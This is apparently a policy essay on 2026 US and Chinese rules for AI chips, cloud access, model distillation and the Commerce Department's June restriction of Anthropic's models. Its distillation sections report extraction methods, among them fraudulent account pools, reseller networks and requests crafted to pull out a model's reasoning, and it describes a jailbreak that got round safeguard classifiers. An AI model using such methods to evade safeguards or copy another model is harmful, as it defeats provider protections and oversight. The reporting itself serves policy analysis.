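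A challenge to the rule as a whole would be difficult for a different reason. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review, so a data centre mostly could not use the arguments about public comment and poorly explained choices that defeated FinCEN's border order. It would have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its statute or violated the Constitution. The users of Tornado Cash won with an argument about the limits of a statute, but many companies that could bring such a case depend on BIS for licences, which gives them a good reason not to sue.

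### The cloud proposal that borrowed from Section 311

The Commerce Department had already tried to regulate computing as a service, using different legal powers. In January 2024 it proposed a rule for American cloud providers, whose customers rent computers over the internet. The rule would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

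The proposal carried out an executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, on his last full day in office, about foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training. The 2021 order contains "special measures" that closely follow Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act:

| | Section 311 | Cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Reasonable grounds for concluding that the target is a primary money laundering concern | Reasonable grounds for concluding that foreigners use American cloud services for malicious cyber activity |
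| Possible targets | Foreign jurisdiction, foreign institution, class of transactions, type of account | Foreign jurisdiction, foreign person |
| Strongest measure | Ban or set conditions on correspondent accounts | Ban or set conditions on cloud accounts |
| Who carries it out | US financial institutions | US cloud providers |
| Who must report | Institutions, if FinCEN chooses measure one | All providers, when a foreign customer trains a covered model |

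In both cases the government also has to consider whether a measure would put American firms at a competitive disadvantage or disrupt legitimate business. The main difference is that Commerce could have cut off a named person or a whole country, but could not have declared a class of transactions, such as rentals above 12,000,000 TPP, to be a concern. The class-based part of the proposal was the standing duty to report training runs, which required no finding against anyone.

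That duty would have helped a regulator count training runs, because the information comes from the company renting out the chips, not the developer. It would also have covered the American data centres that the 2026 rule omits. Cloud providers would have known when a customer rented a large cluster, but they would have had to guess or ask whether the customer was training a model and what the model could do.

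Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the main basis for the reports on training, but left in place his own 2021 order on special measures. Foreign data centres using American chips must therefore screen for Chinese customers under the 2026 rule, while American cloud providers have no equivalent duty for chips in the United States.

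### Effects on Chinese developers

The remote-access rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, and existing arrangements have until February, so it is too early to measure its effect on Chinese developers. The effect may be large. According to National Law Review, as demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in neighbouring countries where companies built data centres to provide computing power to China.

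The rule does not cut Chinese developers off, because BIS can grant licences and developers can still rent computing power below the threshold. Chinese companies may also be able to buy some of the chips they can no longer rent freely. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 has the same TPP rating as the H100. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the buyer to screen remote users, so a Chinese data centre with licensed chips would have to keep out companies that American rules prohibit from using them.

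The November rule also made it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them manufactured abroad. This part of the rule also classifies designers by where they are headquartered, and it restricts some from friendly countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify as "authorized" under the general criteria and must have individual approval from BIS.

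## Can access to AI models be restricted by class?

A Chinese developer that can't rent enough chips can still train its own model on answers bought from a model that runs on someone else's chips. American officials have spent much of 2026 looking for a way to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models this way. But apart from a June directive about two Anthropic models, they have largely let the companies that sell access decide who gets it.

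Distillation can be done on a small scale. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job adverts and official documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve a model made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, and described the process in a 2024 paper.

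### A lawful technique

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation is common and legitimate. Leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A rule against training on another model's answers would therefore forbid much ordinary work, just as FinCEN's definition of mixing covered ordinary privacy habits.

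It is also hard to find a law that a distiller clearly breaks. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, considered four candidates in American law:

- Copyright requires a human author, so a chatbot's answers generally get no protection.
- Trade-secret law protects secrets, and a provider shows its answers to any customer. One federal appeals court did accept that using a bot to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website could be improper. But visitors to that site had only implied permission to look up quotes, while a distiller with a paid account has express permission to ask questions.
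- Contract law is the most direct tool, because the big providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. It does not bind someone who buys saved answers from a data broker.
- The main anti-hacking statute covers unauthorised access, and a paying subscriber has authorisation.

A distiller who opens accounts with stolen cards and false names is in a much weaker legal position, but mostly because of the fraud.

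The objections to distillation are therefore about how it is done. In an April 2026 memo, the White House complained of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of tricks to make models reveal proprietary information, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), "illicit distillation" means an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's abilities without authorisation, though Anthropic did not put a number on "industrial-scale".

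### The allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to distil OpenAI's models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with Claude.

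In September, Anthropic alleged a much larger number, about 190 million exchanges by five Chinese developers. The last column below shows exchanges per account for the episodes where Anthropic gave both figures.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Under 6 in one ten-day episode |
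| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No account figure |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 1,100 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 13 |

Anthropic also accused two companies of getting Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to American models so it could collect its customers' conversations.

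Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory also listed which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies' support matters because Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and outsiders can't inspect its account records. But it is not clear how much of the agencies' evidence came from the American developers.

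China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's report (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)). OpenAI separately linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, not distillation (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)), which leaves open whether it collected the answers.

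Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

### Volume, identity and purpose

A regulator that wanted to forbid harmful distillation as a class could define it by the volume of requests, the use of a false identity, or the use of a model's answers to train a rival.

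Volume is the easiest criterion to observe, because a provider already counts each account's requests for billing, but it is a poor one on these figures. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 exchanges a day and Moonshot's fewer than 6, and a programmer using Claude to write software can make more requests than that in an hour. Although some accounts were surely busier than others, a limit per account would probably miss campaigns that spread their traffic widely. A limit per company would work better, but the provider first has to work out which accounts belong to which company. It also can't see requests sent to its competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, which may help with that.

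A provider can also check identity through payment cards, email addresses and internet connections, or by asking for documents. But Chinese developers mostly reached Claude through resellers, and a reseller knows who its customers are while the provider sees only the reseller's accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated requests (Just Security). A false-identity rule would also cover many people who aren't distilling anything. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so ordinary users there also have to evade the restriction. The rule would not cover SenseTime's alleged purchases of transcripts, because a transcript buyer never opens an account.

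People object to the training of a rival model, which only the rival's developer can observe directly. A provider has to infer it from the requests, which is sometimes easy. Alibaba, for example, allegedly attached the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable as training data because the student model can learn the method as well as the answer. The inference is harder when developers vary their wording. One developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would extract the reasoning.

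Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly went further and forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model got Claude's replies, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because the questions came from real users, Anthropic could not tell from their content that the answers were going into a training set.

A government could demand the training records instead, as the European Commission can from developers that sell in the EU. American officials have no practical way to demand them from developers in Beijing. The criterion also needs a definition of "rival", since the Shanghai researchers trained on OpenAI's answers but were hardly competing with OpenAI.

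### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10,000 heavy accounts, 50 of which are distilling. It could restrict every account above some volume, or it could restrict a list of accounts it has already identified. Precision is the share of restricted accounts that are distilling, and coverage is the share of distilling accounts that it restricts.

| Method | Accounts restricted | Distillers among them | Precision | Coverage |
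|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume rule | 400 | 40 | 10% | 80% |
| List of known accounts | 15 | 15 | 100% | 30% |
| The same list after the 15 reopen under new names | None still in use | 0 | None to measure | 0% |
| Volume rule followed by an identity check | 58 | 38 | 66% | 76% |

The volume rule restricts 360 of the 9,950 innocent accounts, which is under 4 percent. But there are so few distillers that nine out of ten restricted accounts are innocent. Any class rule will have this problem when the conduct it targets is rare, unless its criteria are very good.

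The list restricts no one by mistake, but it misses 35 distillers and becomes useless once the 15 it names open new accounts. This part of the example is realistic. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Just Security reports that replacement accounts appeared within hours of earlier bans. The volume rule still works on the new accounts, at least until the distillers spread their requests across more of them.

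In the last row, the provider uses the volume rule only to decide which customers to ask for identity documents, and it restricts an account only if the customer fails the check. Suppose 340 of the 360 innocent customers pass, and 2 of the 40 distillers pass with borrowed papers. The provider then restricts the accounts of 20 innocent customers and 38 distillers. A rule with 10 percent precision is tolerable if it leads to a request for a passport, but much less so if it leads to a ban or a sanction.

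When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the customer to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, which should keep its ban list useful for longer.

A provider can also approve customers individually, as Anthropic does for its Mythos models. This prevents a distiller from simply opening another account, but all other customers need approval too. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against these models, though it could have missed some.

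The companies' own restrictions may already be having an effect. One unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Zhipu's next flagship model is late partly because American providers have become better at blocking distillation. But Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

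### Bills on model theft

In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill that combines a definition of forbidden conduct with a list of offenders. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The requests to the model must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms of service that forbid using the answers for training.

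Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match between the requests and another model's development schedule. The definition uses all three criteria, but as alternatives or as evidence. A breach of terms is enough by itself, even if the customer used their real name and made few requests.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so a provider could enlarge the class of federal offenders by changing its terms. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. That definition better captures what officials are worried about, though it would probably still miss a company that only bought transcripts.

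Once officials identified the attackers, the State Department would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could freeze their American assets, and a committee would have to vote on whether to add certain offenders to the Entity List. As introduced, the bill requires that vote only for attacks after the government finishes its first assessment, so the companies accused in 2026 would not automatically face a vote over what they had already done.

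The list could include any foreign attacker, so a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms would qualify but an American company would not. Maldonado expects the government to rely largely on evidence from the AI companies and wants it to publish a summary for each name. Otherwise, a listed company could have to answer evidence it had not seen, as FBME Bank did.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0, but the full House has not passed it, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A Senate bill on the same subject, the BLADE Act, has been in the Banking Committee since August. Tiwari notes that both bills apply only to foreign actors.

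The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill introduced on 22 October, would start a step earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing of open models, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). It would then write voluntary standards for preventing attacks. The bill sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. All three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

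### Threats to use the Entity List

The Commerce Department can put a distiller on the Entity List without a new law, because it can already list foreign companies whose activities threaten national security. In April, the House committee on China urged Congress to have Commerce consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for companies whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but he did not say when distillation becomes theft. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to tell ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, according to a Reuters source.

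No one appears to have been listed for distillation so far. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 23 November, Commerce did list a Singapore unit of Alibaba and six other companies, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

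A listing would also do little to stop distillation directly, because it restricts exports, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not counted remote access as an export. The accused companies are already using Claude in breach of Anthropic's rules. The threat is mainly that a company caught distilling could lose access to hardware. That would matter more to Moonshot and Alibaba, which rely heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, than to developers that have moved further towards Chinese chips.

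### China's rule on transferring models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own class rule, which concerns the models themselves instead of their answers. They want to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, many of them in AI, and to require licences for 26 and ban exports of the other 14. A licence requirement would cover the weights and unpublished core technology, such as source code and training methods, of any large model that meets one of three criteria, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy:

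- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the global top ten in public evaluations.

The compute threshold is the same as California's, but it would not cover any Chinese model released by 20 October, since none had used more than about 2 × 10^25 operations. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so a model can have very many parameters without using correspondingly many operations. The parameter threshold covers Chinese models better, and four already exceeded it.

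Developers can choose how many parameters to use, though. In late November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, GLM-5.4 has the abilities the ministries want to control but is well below the parameter threshold.

The top-ten criterion could still cover it, but that criterion is very loose. A model can qualify on overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or "others", and the ministries did not name a ranking to use. Rankings often disagree, so a new one could presumably bring a developer into the class.

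The ministries allowed a month for comments on the catalogue but required exporters to register transfers of all 40 technologies immediately, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement and thinks officials are collecting data before they decide what to license. FinCEN, by contrast, had to make a finding before it could demand reports on mixing.

Registration applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses the technology abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The last category would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese authorities reviewed that purchase and reversed it. Selling a model's answers to foreign customers from a server in China doesn't obviously fit any category, so the rule would probably not stop an American company from distilling a Chinese model. The Commerce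 Ministry reserved the power to add other kinds of transfer.

It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights counts as an export, which matters because most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publication. The ministry has said that technology already in the public domain is exempt, so a developer with a 2-trillion-parameter model has a reason to publish it before the catalogue becomes final.

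## What happened when the US government named one AI developer?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter. Anthropic had no thresholds to compare its models with, whereas a Chinese developer can compare its model with the thresholds Beijing has proposed and guess whether it will need an export licence. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called the restriction the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public already used widely.

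### The letter of 12 June

In April, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, and kept it from everyone else because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. On Tuesday 9 June, the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, and anyone could use it. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

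On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

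Anthropic kept the models available. At 5:21 p.m. it received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have an individual licence, until further notice, to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

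The letter named the seller but defined the forbidden customers as a class. That class included everyone in allied countries, as well as foreign nationals living in the United States, some of whom worked for Anthropic. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, complained to Reuters that the order even stopped the company's Canadian and British employees from doing research (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

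In practice, the restriction also cut off Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

### Why officials acted, and why Anthropic objected

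Lutnick said the reason was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Journalists who saw the letter did not report any supporting facts in it.

Officials gave further reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

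According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had already threatened export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), a source said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

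Anthropic disputed most of this. People close to the company said it had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had its approval. They denied that it had refused to resolve the problem and said it had cut off the foreign company, a global telecoms firm, without being threatened. A spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in the June talks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

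The company later tested that claim and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

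Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others agreed with its conclusion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. Officials have not published an evaluation that shows otherwise.

The government could still reasonably worry that a worse bypass might follow the one found within days of the launch, even though that one had harmless results. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from those skills. But Anthropic had said at the launch that jailbreaks were likely, and if officials did approve the release, they accepted that risk only three days before the letter.

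### From one company to a list of customers

Anthropic's technical staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos.

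The government had moved from naming a seller to approving its customers by name. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. That makes some sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than the safeguards.

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to let the government test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release.

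According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter committed Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objected that the letter included no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm was hardly neutral, since it had represented a customer that sued over the shutdown, but "circumstances change" is a very loose test.

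### What was legally new

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a particular company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

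Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, not the model. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and Lutnick did not identify that other item. He also could not have put the models in an existing category on the control list because, as a Harvard Law Review blog essay explains, the relevant category would have come from the Diffusion Rule.

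The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the model's weights stay on servers in the United States and only access to its abilities crosses the border. Under export law, even giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, called a "deemed export". Under the June letter's theory, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office could therefore receive an export by asking Fable a question. That theory contradicted the Bureau of Industry and Security's long-standing advice to cloud companies, which is still on its website. The November chip rule avoids part of this problem because it restricts the hardware behind a rented service.

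The third novelty was that Lutnick used the military-intelligence provision, which concerns particular countries, to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking capabilities gave some factual basis for the fear of diversion, but found no precedent for the worldwide reach. The government could answer that a ban limited to certain countries could be evaded, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through France. That is true, but the same argument applies to nearly every online service, and it would turn a rule about a few countries into a rule about all of them.

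Two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

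On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington, DC to cancel the directive. The company had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Tornado Cash users had won with the same type of argument about a different statute.

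Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Unlike the Tornado Cash users, it did not keep litigating for a final ruling, so no judge has decided whether a model is an export-controlled technology or whether answering a question is an export, and Commerce can use both theories again.

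### The executive order and its secret threshold

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses the same danger very differently. He told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

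All of this is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, rules out using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order did not define "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

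The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. People briefed by officials said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and excludes models whose weights anyone can download (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). A source quoted in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The Next Web reported that the benchmark and the threshold are classified, and that officials share them with developers "as appropriate".

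The framework is a hybrid rule, but developers outside the briefings can't tell whether they are in the class. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that other firms would stay out because they did not know enough about the rules. Smaller developers also feared that customers would prefer government-approved closed models.

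Some secrecy is defensible. A published test of hacking skill might reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry American officials, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. FinCEN gave a similar answer when FBME Bank asked how many suspicious transactions were too many. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish what kind of ability they measure, what happens to a model that reaches the threshold, and how a developer can contest the result.

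### OpenAI's limited release

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

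OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it announced a preview for approved partners, with a wider release in the coming weeks. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, but said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

Both companies therefore spent the end of June serving lists of approved customers, but Anthropic was under a legal order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI was following a request it could in theory have refused. The difference partly reflects timing, since GPT-5.6 was not yet public, and officials would add that Anthropic had turned down their requests first.

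### Was this licensing?

The Trump administration says it opposes licensing AI models, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it has built such a system and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the order. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House, whatever the text said. An official seemed to confirm this by saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration.

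Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold. Anthropic's objection was narrower: it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The administration's defenders can point out that the executive order imposes no obligations. An essay in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system this way even if he had wanted to, because he cited no statute that allows one, and courts would have stopped him. OpenAI described its own limits as temporary, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

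The reply is right about the order, but it doesn't apply to the letter, which required a licence. It is also less convincing in OpenAI's case than it seems. Anthropic's best models had been offline for nearly two weeks when the White House made its request, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. The framework was legally voluntary, but that word poorly describes the choice facing a company with a model ready to launch.

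### Older disputes and other names

The administration had singled out Anthropic before the letter. In March, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for Pentagon contractors to act on. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which it called two narrow exceptions. It challenged the designation in court, and by June there were cases in both Washington and California. An open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation urged Congress to ensure that officials use such designations only for their intended purpose.

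Sacks denied any link between the March dispute and the June letter, which is hard for an outsider to check. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their spending and had worked briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the government's action was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A general rule would not have removed all suspicion, but officials would have had to write down a reason that also applied to other developers. Anthropic would have struggled to prove unequal treatment in court, because the government said no other model had reached Mythos's level.

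The Commerce Department had named AI developers before, but they were Chinese. In January 2025, it added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying their research helped modernise China's military. In March 2025, it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds large models. A listing restricts exports to a company but doesn't restrict its research, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 almost two years after it was listed.

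These Chinese developers got a more formal process than Anthropic did, with a committee vote and a published reason. The public learned the terms of Anthropic's letter from journalists who had seen copies.

### What a published class rule would have changed

If Commerce had published a licensing rule for advanced models in the spring, Anthropic would have had time to apply for a licence, build a nationality check or delay the release, and its customers could have arranged a substitute. Public comment would probably also have revealed that Anthropic could not distinguish Canadians from Americans, which officials either did not know or did not think important on 12 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security can skip public comment, but even a rule issued without it would have let developers read the requirements before they launched.

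How a rule would have treated Anthropic's rivals depends on its criterion. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two criteria. The government can ask whether a model gives an adversary something new, or whether it has a dangerous ability, even if other models share it. The table applies both criteria to three models, using Anthropic's test results and the officials' view that only Mythos had reached the critical level.

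| Criterion | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name appears in the 12 June letter | Restricted | Free | Free |
| Known jailbreak gives users hacking help they can't get elsewhere | Free | Free | Free |
| Model can find software flaws and show how to exploit one | Restricted | Restricted | Meets the test, but the developer is in China |
| Underlying model is as good at hacking as Mythos | Restricted | Free | Free |

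If Anthropic's tests were right, a rule restricting only models with new abilities would not have covered Fable. A rule restricting models with any hacking skill would have covered most of the industry's products, including several of Anthropic's older ones, while users could still turn to a Chinese model. Anthropic made much the same complaint about applying the government's June standard to everybody.

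The last criterion is closest to what officials said they wanted. In early June only Anthropic would have met it, so the immediate effect on its rivals would have been the same as under the letter. But if GPT-5.6 had later reached the threshold, OpenAI would have faced the same duty and penalties as Anthropic, and neither company's relations with the White House should have mattered.

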